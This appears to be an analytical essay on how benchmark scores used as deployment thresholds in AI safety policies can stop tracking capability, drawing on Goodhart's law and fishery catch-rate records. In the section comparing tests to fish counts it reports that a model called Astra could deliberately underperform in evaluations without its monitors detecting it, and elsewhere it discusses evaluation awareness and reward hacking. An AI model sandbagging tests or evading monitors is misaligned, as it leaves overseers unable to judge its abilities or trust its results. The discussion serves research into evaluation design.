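# How benchmark metrics stop tracking capability once they are used to set deployment limits

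## How a test score comes to limit the release of an AI model

Companies test AI models before release. Much of this testing helps engineers see whether a new model beats the old one and helps customers decide which model to pay for. Since September 2023, companies have also published safety policies that tie a model's release to its test results. If a model is too good at certain dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, the company promises to add protections before releasing it or to hold it back. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found twelve companies with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set levels of ability that call for new protections. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use but lets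 them choose those thresholds.

All of this assumes that a test result remains a good guide to a model's abilities once the model's release depends on it, and that assumption may be false.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Capability is what a model can do when a competent user makes a serious effort to get it done. Testers cannot observe capability directly, because they see only how a model performs on particular tasks with particular instructions and tools. A benchmark score is therefore an indicator, a measured number that stands in for something that cannot be measured directly. A deployment limit is a rule that restricts a model's release or use, or requires safeguards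 first. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the limit starts to apply. Many company policies instead define the threshold in words, as something the model can do, and someone then has to judge from the test results whether the model has reached it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things a rule could be based on: the computing power used in training, risk, and capability. Computing power is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it (more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations puts a model in a stricter class), but it is a poor guide to danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the underlying concern, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability is more closely tied to risk than computing power is, and easier to evaluate than risk itself, so the paper recommends that companies mainly rely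 on it when deciding whether to go ahead. A benchmark adds another link, since the score stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. The link between capability and risk can fail because a capable model does little harm if few people want to misuse it or if society has good defences. Setting a limit on scores can weaken the other link, between score and capability.

### A model that must score low

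METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example draft for developers whose models trail the leading ones, shows most clearly how a score can work as a limit because it spells out each step from test to release. The draft is not binding, and METR's *Published company policies* describes the organisation's drafts as "illustrative only".

Suppose a small company adopts the template and trains a new model. As far as catastrophic risk goes, the company may regard the model as safe to develop and release if three conditions hold:

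- The model scores below a set value on every test of general ability. The examples are MMLU, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH and HumanEval (small programming tasks).
- It also scores below a set value on every cheap test related to a dangerous skill. For biology the template suggests LAB-Bench ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, and BioLP-Bench. For hacking it suggests eyeballvul, and for the automation of AI research it suggests LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.
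- The company has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

METR's template leaves the threshold for each test blank for the developer to fill in, and supplies only reference scores. On ProtocolQA, human experts got 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview got 73.1% and its GPT-4o got 57.4%. On LiveCodeBench, the only reference score is 48.8%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the template, developers should set thresholds for dangerous skills well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. The reference models are all from 2024, and the template's baseline, the frontier of early 2024, is an example that a developer may change.

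If the company writes 50% in the ProtocolQA blank and the model scores 53%, the stricter measures begin, even if the model stays under every other value. The company must then look for tasks that anyone with the dangerous capability would have to be able to do, and show that the model cannot do them. The testers have to try as hard as a malicious actor with the full model might, which could mean retraining it for harmful tasks, connecting it to tools or running several copies together. A committee inside the company and an outside organisation then review the report and decide which capabilities they can rule out. For any they cannot rule out, the company adds the required protections or stops development and release until it has them. It repeats the process at least every six months, because better tools and techniques can make an existing model more capable.

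A score of 53% therefore ends the presumption that the model is safe and starts an expensive inquiry, but it does not forbid the release. With a score of 49%, the company would have avoided that inquiry. Under such a rule, a low score from a capable model is thus a more serious mistake than a high score from a harmless one, which only wastes money. METR's template describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the thresholds conservatively for safety. Such a margin can allow for ordinary imprecision, but it may not be enough if the benchmark becomes a worse indicator because people have started to rely on it.

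### A release at the frontier

The leading developers mostly define their limits by describing capabilities, and use test scores as evidence of whether a model has them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity without using a benchmark score. A model reaches that level if, roughly, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

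In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level after strong results in preliminary tests. OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. Much as in METR's template, failing to rule out a capability was enough to trigger restrictions. By 3 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model that day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, lists the measures that came with the classification: encryption of the stored model, stricter isolation, alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, and monitoring of all its work with tools.

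Crossing the threshold changed the terms of the model's release but did not prevent it. The company that built the model also ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided which safeguards were enough, though it had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities too. A developer can also hold a model back when no capability score requires it. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

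### Which way the pressure runs

Once a decision depends on a score, people have a stake in its value, and the rule determines whether they benefit from a high or low one. Developers benefit from high scores on public leaderboards, which rank models by score. Under limits on dangerous capability, they benefit from low scores, which bring fewer obligations. Under limits on safety behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or tells the truth under pressure, they benefit from any score that counts as a pass. The numerical limits that xAI has set for its own models are of this type. In a fishery whose quota (the number or weight of animals that people may take in a period) follows an indicator of abundance, the fishing industry benefits from a high indicator because it allows a bigger catch.

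A company would like a high LiveCodeBench score for its launch announcement and, if it has adopted METR's template, a low one for its safety file. The two scores can differ without any cheating, because the developer has some choice in how to run the test. The o1-preview score on ProtocolQA came from giving the model 32 tries at each question and taking the most common answer, while the reference score for OpenAI's o1 on BioLP-Bench came from a single try. The template permits methods like repeated sampling "where appropriate", and the developer decides when they are appropriate. Both scores also come from models with safety measures in place. If such a model declines to answer a biology question, it loses the mark even if it could have answered correctly.

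Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools or further training. When a high score can restrict a model's release, more elicitation can only hurt the company that pays for it. A team can stop early without lying, and may not notice the incentive. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies.

Pressure can also lead a developer to weaken the threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold scores can choose lenient ones or raise them later. METR's template lets the developer change the scores if a committee approves the update at least two weeks ahead and the company publishes it. Raising a threshold from 50% to 60% weakens the limit without making the test less informative, so it is a different failure from a test that no longer tracks capability.

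Experts expect such problems. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly 166 specialists agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds scored 1.44. The statement that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control, scored 1.20. About 118 of the participants rated these statements. The scores measure how worried the specialists were, not how often these problems occur.

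### Three explanations for a score

After a limit has been in force for some time, the score can look suspicious because it sits just under the threshold, has stopped moving, or has jumped. This can have three different explanations, which people who argue about metrics often fail to distinguish.

Limit-driven decoupling occurs when the link between an indicator and the quantity it stands for weakens because a limit depends on the indicator. For example, a company might cut its elicitation effort until its model scores under 50% on ProtocolQA. The model could help a would-be weapon maker just as much as before, and the company would have had no reason to test it so weakly without the limit.

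Another is background decay, where the link weakens for reasons unrelated to the limit. The usual reason is saturation, which happens when top models score so high that the test no longer separates them or puts a bound on their ability. OpenAI dropped two older sets of tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models had saturated them. Benchmarks also become less informative when their questions leak into training data. Both problems affect tests that have never been part of any rule, so it would be a mistake to blame a limit for them.

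The remaining explanation is true change, in which the indicator works and the underlying quantity has moved. Astra's classification most naturally suggests that the model can do more than earlier ones. True change also covers a case that critics of metrics tend to miss. A company might keep its biology score low by removing dangerous material from the training data, and end up with a model that knows less about pathogens. The limit caused the low score there too, but by lowering the capability, as intended.

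Telling these apart takes two comparisons. An independent measurement of the underlying quantity can show whether the indicator is right, and so whether the change is real. If the indicator is wrong, checking the same indicator in a place or period without a limit helps to show whether the limit caused the error. Both comparisons are hard to make for AI models, and the cases are often mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of one family of attacks, after training against an automated attacker of the same type that supplies the tests. This might reflect real robustness or familiarity with one attacker's methods. In its separate tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI sensibly took half of the fixed attack prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training.

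### Why look at fish

Limits on AI models are only a few years old, and most have been applied in only a handful of decisions. Managers of fisheries and game animals have much longer experience. They set a quota, watch an indicator such as the catch per day at sea or the size of the horns that hunters bring home, and set the quota again the next season. In some cases, scientists have later counted the animals from research vessels or aircraft, so the old indicator can be checked against something close to the true population. The incentives are also similar, because catch figures often come from crews whose income depends on the quota, just as an AI developer usually runs the tests that decide its own obligations.

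A fishing crew can choose where to drop its nets, much as a developer can choose how to run a test. The comparison fails for what is being measured, because fish do not know they are being counted and cannot choose the result, while an AI model may know it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform on purpose in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This happened in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors, so it is evidence that Astra can do this, not that it usually does.

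Harvesting also changes the stock. If the quota is too high, fewer fish remain, and a sound indicator should then fall. Releasing a model does not reduce its capability, so setting a threshold too loosely would not lower the next year's scores. Any damage would occur outside the test, and people may not connect the two. A developer also replaces its model within months, while a fishery manager can follow one population for decades. Fishery and hunting records can therefore show how an indicator fails under a limit and how long people took to notice, but estimating how fast this happens in AI requires evidence from AI.

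## Theory: why an indicator weakens when a limit depends on it

The records from fisheries and AI testing are easier to interpret with some idea of how a limit could make an indicator less reliable. The best-known account comes from central banking.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s the Bank of England thought it understood the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. Economists had fitted equations to past data, and one of them, L. D. Price, judged the fit good enough to make such equations "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche re-examined that conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). In September 1971 the authorities had introduced new arrangements called "competition and credit control", and in the following years the equations failed to forecast "at all accurately", according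 to the Bank's *A transactions demand for money* (1978).

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, reviewed this experience in a paper for a conference in Sydney in 1975. In the paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he calls the attempt to run the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". He became famous for writing there that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

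His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the observation behind the remark. Many central banks had adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money has several definitions, and each bank tended to pick the one that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of that, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that central banks had picked as targets.

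Targeted and untargeted measures went through the same oil shock, so comparing them is a reasonable way to separate the effect of targeting from background decay. The comparison is not conclusive, because the relationship that looks steadiest among several usually looks that way partly by chance, and it tends to weaken whether or not anyone targets it. Goodhart himself calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on "some limited empirical observation".

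Goodhart's explanation is that when authorities change how they control something, the people they control have a reason to change their behaviour, which economists call the Lucas critique. He adds that officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore it when someone manipulates the figures. This second point matters for AI companies that judge their own models against their own limits.

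Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar view independently and apparently earlier. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which can be a good guide to achievement under ordinary teaching. When scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as a guide and the teaching gets worse. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

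Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's laws make different claims. Goodhart's is about forecasting, and says that a relationship that held while nobody relied on it tends to stop holding once someone does. Campbell's is about people, and says that the more a number is used in decisions, the more likely they are to corrupt both the number and the process it monitors. Strathern's is the easiest to remember but the least careful, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". It also refers to targets, and a 50% limit on a dangerous capability is not an ordinary target, because nobody wants every model to score exactly 50%. Campbell's wording fits deployment limits best because it covers any use of a number in a decision.

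### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper, G is the quantity that a regulator cares about and M is the measured proxy. The regulator cannot see G, so it accepts everything with M at or above a threshold c. A limit on dangerous capability works in the opposite direction, since the developer may release freely when the score falls below c, but the same mathematics applies with the signs reversed.

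Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than error in the measurement. The model is M = G + normal error. Anything that scores far from the average probably owes some of the distance to luck, so its true value probably lies closer to the average than its score does. Suppose that true ability among new models averages 55 with a standard deviation of 6, and that the score has error with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of a model's ability is then

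55 + k × (score − 55), where k = 6² / (6² + 3²) = 0.8.

A model that scores 49 has an estimated ability of 50.2. Under a score threshold of 50, the regulator would clear it, although its true ability is slightly more likely than not to be above 50.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of reasoning agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a regulator who knows the averages and the errors can correct for them. Both are right, since the error stays but moving the cut-off from 50 to 48.75 would bring the estimated ability at the cut-off to exactly 50. One critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. The doubt seems fair, since nobody reacts to anything here. The score was just as imprecise before the limit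 existed, but the imprecision didn't matter until then.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship does not hold. In the simplest model, G = M + x up to some value a, and G = M + y beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so that the relationship between readings and storm damage changes at that point. Sometimes the range is sound but the formula is too simple. Someone fits a straight line to a curve, and the error stays small until selection moves far along it. (Fishery scientists use a power curve for a bend of this kind between catch rates and the number of fish.)

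A limit that rewards low scores can reach such a boundary at the bottom of the scale. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets about 25%. Above that value, a higher score normally indicates more knowledge. A model that answers every question and gets only 5% right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them. If a model scores 5% because it refused most of the questions, the score shows little about what it knows. A rule that treats 5% as safer than 25% therefore applies the relationship between score and knowledge where it no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because they involve a sharp change outside the observed range.

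In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on the system and its own action breaks the link. Suppose that a programming test and the ability to attack computer systems both depend on general programming skill, X:

- test score M = X + error
- attack ability G = X + other influences

If X varies a lot between models, M is a good guide to G. With a variance of 9 in X and 1 in each of the other terms, the correlation between M and G is 0.9. Suppose a limit on the test score then leads every developer to hold programming skill at the same level, just under the threshold. X no longer varies, so the correlation falls to zero. The remaining differences in attack ability come from things the test does not measure, such as special training in security. The limit may still have done some good by holding X down. But differences in the score no longer indicate differences in attack ability, so tightening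 the limit further on the basis of that score would be a mistake.

Someone can also act on a link in the chain between G and M, or on M alone. A teacher who changes the grades raises M without teaching students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a case from AI training, where a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer) stands in for human judgement. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. A rule that allowed an AI system to be deployed once its answers scored highly enough would also allow systems that scored well only because their answers were long.

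Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is error, and the other party selects for its own goal multiplied by X. That product may be unrelated to what the other party wants over all possible cases, but the two are correlated among the cases the regulator accepts. For instance, a developer with several capable versions of a model could submit the most valuable of those that happened to test badly.

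They also describe incentives that backfire, which they call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, which they call supposed history, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, the regulator attaches a reward to M, and the other party finds a cause of M that the regulator had ignored because it never used to vary. Elicitation effort could be such a cause. It explains little of the difference in scores between models while every developer tries hard, but it begins to affect scores once a limit makes some developers try less.

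Even honest runs leave room for this, because the developer can choose which of them to report. Suppose that a model's true ability is 52, the threshold is 50, and each run's score has normal error with a standard deviation of 3. The threshold is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the true value, so a single run falls below 50 about 25% of the time. The probability that five independent runs all stay at or above 50 is 0.7475<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. A developer who reports only the lowest of the five therefore has about a 77% chance of clearing a model that the limit should catch. The average of the five would fall below 50 only about 7% of the time, so the extra runs can make the test much better or much worse, depending on which score the developer reports.

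The calculation assumes independent errors. If the error comes from the questions themselves, every run shares it, and repetition neither helps nor hurts much.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Choosing among honest runs, trying less hard and altering a result all fall under it, and a regulator would need a different remedy for each. The line between causal and adversarial failures also blurs in a company's own safety policy, because the company is regulating itself.

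### When effort moves to what the test covers

A developer can meet a limit honestly and still weaken the indicator. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of this in 1991. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several tasks. The principal, who employs the agent, values all the tasks but can measure only some, so the agent's reward depends on those. The agent then shifts effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure.

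Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, raises a similar worry about conservation. The Red List Index is based on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's assessments of how close species are to extinction, and governments wanted indicators of this kind for a 2010 biodiversity target. Newton argues that using the index in this way could change which conservation work gets done, as in the multitask model. It could also change how assessors rate species, which would damage the measurement itself. He presents both effects as risks and recommends safeguards against manipulation.

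*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI, with the designer as the principal and the AI system in training as the agent. The same reasoning applies to a developer under a regulator's limit, although the paper does not make that step. Each quality of the output has a true importance w. The agent acts as if a tested quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and an untested one only (1 − λ)w. λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives behaviour.

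Suppose a developer has to pass a test of whether its model refuses a published list of harmful requests. Refusing harmful requests that are not on the list matters just as much, but nobody tests it. The developer has 100 hours to spend, and the quality of each kind of refusal is proportional to the square root of the hours spent on it. Total quality is highest when the developer spends 50 hours on each. If the developer gives unlisted requests half the weight of listed ones, it spends 80 hours on the list and 20 on everything else. Compared with the even split, quality on the list, which the test measures, rises by 26%, quality off the list falls by 37%, and total quality, which the regulator cares about, falls by about 5%.

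Wang and Huang prove this in general form. They assume that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, effort is limited and the agent responds to the evaluation. The untested dimensions then get less effort than they should, provided that every dimension gets some effort in both the ideal plan and the agent's. This condition matters more than the paper suggests, because if the ideal plan already puts all effort into the tested quality, the agent's plan is identical to it and nobody loses anything.

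The other proved result concerns AI systems that use tools such as web browsers or code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. A team that ran five checks per tool would cover at most 91%, 48% and 10% of them, respectively. As the number of tools grows, coverage approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number. This follows from the assumptions, but it counts everything to be checked equally. The unchecked items could be trivial, so falling coverage does not measure how much harm results.

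Wang and Huang's proved results assume that the agent takes the evaluation as given. They conjecture that above some level of capability, in what they call the Campbell regime, the agent would gain from using resources to weaken the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. Adding more tests could then be self-defeating, and over some range a more capable system could leave its designer worse off. Their argument for this is only partial. It needs the extra assumption that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, and they have not shown in general that there is a single level of capability above which manipulation is worthwhile.

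### Large errors

The harm that selection can do also depends on the distribution of measurement errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large, they find only a very weak version of Goodhart's law. Selecting on the measure still improves the goal, but by less than it improves the measure.

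Other errors have heavy tails, which means that very large values are rare but not negligible. In a power law, for instance, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks only as a fixed power of that value. An extreme score can come from an extreme true value of the goal or from an extreme error, and it usually comes from whichever has the heavier tail. Selecting on extreme scores therefore remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top values of the measure.

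A simpler case shows how this could happen under a limit that rewards low scores. Suppose models' true abilities average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3. In one test in a thousand, a fault in the test software also lowers the score by 30 points. Models that score between 45 and 50 are mostly weaker models, with an average ability of about 51. Models that score below 35 are almost all ordinary models affected by the fault, with an average ability of about 58. A regulator who took the lowest scores as the best evidence of safety would therefore choose the more capable models.

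These results rest on assumptions that a real benchmark may not meet. The basic model adds the error to the goal and treats the two as independent, so it leaves out errors that grow with ability, such as a capable model deliberately doing badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming independence. The results also concern extreme values, but a percentage score cannot have a true power-law tail because it is bounded by 0 and 100. The question for a benchmark is whether large errors are more common than large differences in ability near the threshold. A regulator would need many repeated tests to find out, since faults that occur once in a thousand runs are unlikely to show up in ten.

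Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong optimisation will plausibly turn a proxy against its purpose by default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are writing about the training of general-purpose AI, where optimisation can continue indefinitely. Under a deployment limit of 50, however, a developer whose model scores below 50 gains nothing more from reaching 30, so the pressure is concentrated on models near the threshold and largely stops once they are below it. This makes extreme failures less likely, but a developer whose model scores 52 still has reason to push the score down. Nobody can know the breaking point in advance here either, because observations from before the limit cannot show how people will behave under it.

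### Measures that survive

Some measures keep working after people start using them, and if none did, no threshold would be worth setting. The blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) rejects the literal version of the law with the example of hand washing. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and governments then passed laws to encourage food workers to wash. Taken literally, the law implies that the relationship should have collapsed. The post uses the example against Goodhart's own wording, where "tend to" allows exceptions, but the example does refute Strathern's sentence as a universal rule.

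Washing removes germs, so a policy that increases washing acts on a cause of disease. In Manheim's contrasting case, a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more might start giving marks for questions, and would probably get many that help nobody learn. Students who asked questions had tended to be interested in the subject, but marks can produce questions without that interest. Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, likewise reads the law as a claim about intermediate targets, such as a measure of the money supply that a central bank controls only because it has moved with something more important. A benchmark score is also an intermediate target, and how well it keeps tracking capability depends on how people can change it.

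A model can score below its ability on a capability test much more easily than above it. A model that writes a working attack on a well-defended system has shown that it can do so, but a capable model can easily fail to write one. Leaving aside leaked answers and luck, the score equals ability minus a shortfall that cannot be negative. So a high score is strong evidence that a model has a capability, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not, and clearing a model means relying on the low score. A leaderboard rewards developers for reducing the shortfall, while a limit on dangerous capability rewards them for leaving it alone or letting it grow, so the same benchmark could become a better indicator under the first use and a worse one under the second.

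A score can keep tracking capability even where gaming is possible, as long as gaming costs more than complying. Suppose a developer must lower a score by four points. Removing dangerous material from the training data would cost $2 million and actually lower the capability. Testing the model half-heartedly would cost $100,000, plus a $10 million penalty if caught. With a 10% chance of discovery, gaming costs $1.1 million on average, and a developer who looks only at cost will game the test. With a 30% chance, gaming the same benchmark costs $3.1 million on average, and the developer will comply. The chance of discovery depends on factors Manheim lists for judging whether a metric resists corruption, such as who can alter the data and whether one side knows things the other cannot check.

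Effort spent on a tested quality may also improve an untested one. Wang and Huang mention that more careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. A test of accuracy alone would then cause less distortion than their basic model implies. They expect some distortion to remain as long as some untested quality is imperfectly correlated with all the tested ones. They accept that the problem disappears if the evaluation covers everything, which they think is possible in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) but unrealistic for general AI.

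Some uses of Goodhart's law are also too broad because they include failures that do not depend on anyone using the measure. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that benchmarks do not show general intelligence. They group leaked questions, badly built tests and tuning for leaderboards as failures with a common structure, which they identify with Goodhart's law. Tuning for a leaderboard fits the law, but a badly built test would be faulty even if nobody relied on it.

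### How large, and how fast

The models show that a limit can weaken an indicator, and which conditions make this more or less likely. They can't be used to work out the size of the effect without observed data. In the example of the 100 hours, the loss was about 5% with λ at 0.5. Wang and Huang's theorem would also be true with λ at 0.1, where the loss would be about 0.1%, too small for anyone to notice, and with λ at 0.9, where it would be about 23%.

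The models also don't predict how quickly an indicator weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe what goes wrong without giving a timescale, and Wang and Huang's model covers a single period, leaving learning and reputation for later work. A developer could learn to get under a threshold in a week, or might never try. Measurements from one setting may also not apply to another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its curves to models capable of manipulating the proxy, since the models in its experiments were too weak to do so. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without the evaluation. A regulator would need the same comparison for developers, before and after a limit takes effect.

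## Fishery records: catch rates that stayed high while stocks fell

Fisheries have the long records that the theory lacks. A common indicator in them is catch per unit effort (CPUE), the catch divided by the fishing effort spent. If a trawler (a ship that drags a net) catches 12 tonnes of cod in 10 hours of towing, its CPUE is 1.2 tonnes an hour. The figure is cheap, because crews keep logbooks anyway. What managers want to know is N, the abundance of fish in the sea, and the simplest assumption is that the catch rate is proportional to it:

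CPUE = qN

Here q is the catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If q stays constant, a 30% fall in CPUE means there are 30% fewer fish.

### From the logbook to the quota

A large trawler in spring may catch more per hour than a small one in autumn, so assessors fit a statistical model that removes the effects of vessel, gear, month and area, leaving a yearly index. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) traces how Canadian government scientists used such an index for northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, in the years before the fishery closed in 1992.

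An index gives only a trend. To get a number of fish, the assessors reconstructed the stock from records of how many fish of each age the fleets had caught. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, give the formula for fish born in the same year:

N<sub>this year</sub> = C × e<sup>m/2</sup> + N<sub>next year</sub> × e<sup>m</sup>

C is the year's catch and m is the natural death rate, which assessors usually assumed to be 0.2 (about 18% of the fish die each year if nobody fishes). If crews catch 10 million six-year-old cod and 20 million survive to the next year, there must have been about 35.5 million at the start.

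Nobody knows how many fish have survived to the present, so assessors choose the number that makes the reconstruction fit the index best. If they choose 40 million when the truth is 20 million, the latest estimate is 100% too high, but the estimate for the year before is only 69% too high. The error is smaller still for earlier years, because recorded catches make up more of the total. Estimates for past years therefore become fairly reliable with time, but managers set the quota as a share of the newest estimate, which depends most on the index.

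### When the catch rate falls too slowly

The catch rate need not be proportional to abundance. A more general form is

CPUE = qN<sup>β</sup>

When β equals 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. When β is above 1, the catch rate falls faster than the stock, and managers cut the quota more than they need to. The dangerous case is β below 1, when the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock. Fishery scientists call this hyperstability.

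Suppose β = 0.65 and the quota is 200,000 tonnes from a stock of 1 million tonnes, or 20%. If the stock falls by 80%, CPUE falls by only about 65%, to 0.2<sup>0.65</sup> (about 35%) of its old value. A manager who scales the quota to CPUE then sets it at about 70,000 tonnes. That is 35% of the remaining 200,000 tonnes, about 1.75 times the intended share. If the stock halves again, the manager cuts the quota again, but the share taken still rises to about 45%.

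Hyperstability can arise without any misreporting. A catch rate reflects how densely fish are packed where the boats are fishing, while the size of the stock also depends on how much sea the fish occupy. If a stock shrinks to a fifth of its size and gathers in a fifth of its former area, its density is unchanged, and boats that find the fish will catch as many per hour as before.

Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, measured how common hyperstability is. They compiled 297 series that paired CPUE with abundance estimates from research trawl surveys. Survey ships usually tow their nets at randomly chosen positions, including places fishing crews would skip, so their catches aren't skewed toward dense schools as the fleet's are. Harley and his co-authors used models that allow for survey error, because some of it would look like hyperstability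 in a simple curve fit.

They treated the β of each series as a draw from a common distribution and estimated that distribution for cod, for flatfish and for the gadiformes, the order of fish that includes cod. The mean β was between 0.64 and 0.75. Cod showed the least hyperstability, but even for cod, 76% of the distribution was below 1. Simulations suggested that the estimates were about 10% too high, which would put the mean between roughly 0.58 and 0.68.

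The catch rates were also noisy. Even the most precise indices, those for flatfish, had a typical error of about 42% of their value. A manager could easily miss a 20% fall in the stock in a single year, even with β at exactly 1. Harley and colleagues found little difference in β between species, ages or types of gear, which suggests that hyperstability is a general feature of commercial catch rates. Their finding doesn't show whether a quota makes it worse, because that would require comparing fisheries with and without quotas.

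### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Managers divide its range from north to south into areas 2J (off southern Labrador), 3K and 3L (which includes the northern Grand Bank). In the 1960s the reported catch, most of it taken by foreign fleets, passed 800,000 tonnes in one year, and by the early 1970s the stock was falling fast. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977. Canadian trawlers then took over most of the offshore fishery, and the stock partly recovered.

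Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, report that about 450,000 tonnes of cod had gathered within 7,000 square kilometres by the spring of 1990. Abundance then fell fivefold, but catch per unit effort (CPUE) rose. The fish became more densely packed as their number fell, a pattern Rose and Kulka call hyperaggregation. They conclude that misread catch rates contributed to inflated quotas.

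*Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) tracks the cod by area. Trawlers' catch rates peaked in 2J in 1988, in 3K in 1990 and in 3L in 1992. In the winter of 1991, the fishery failed completely in the north while boats further south were still doing very well. Much of the remaining stock was in the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the boundary between 3K and 3L, where the researchers measured the fish by sonar every June.

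| Year | Cod in the corridor in June (tonnes) | Trawlers' catch rate in the corridor the previous winter |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 450,000 | Above the level of the 1980s |
| 1991 | 300,000 | At its peak |
| 1992 | 100,000 | Still high |
| 1993 | 20,000 | No Canadian fishery |
| 1994 | 2,000 | No Canadian fishery |

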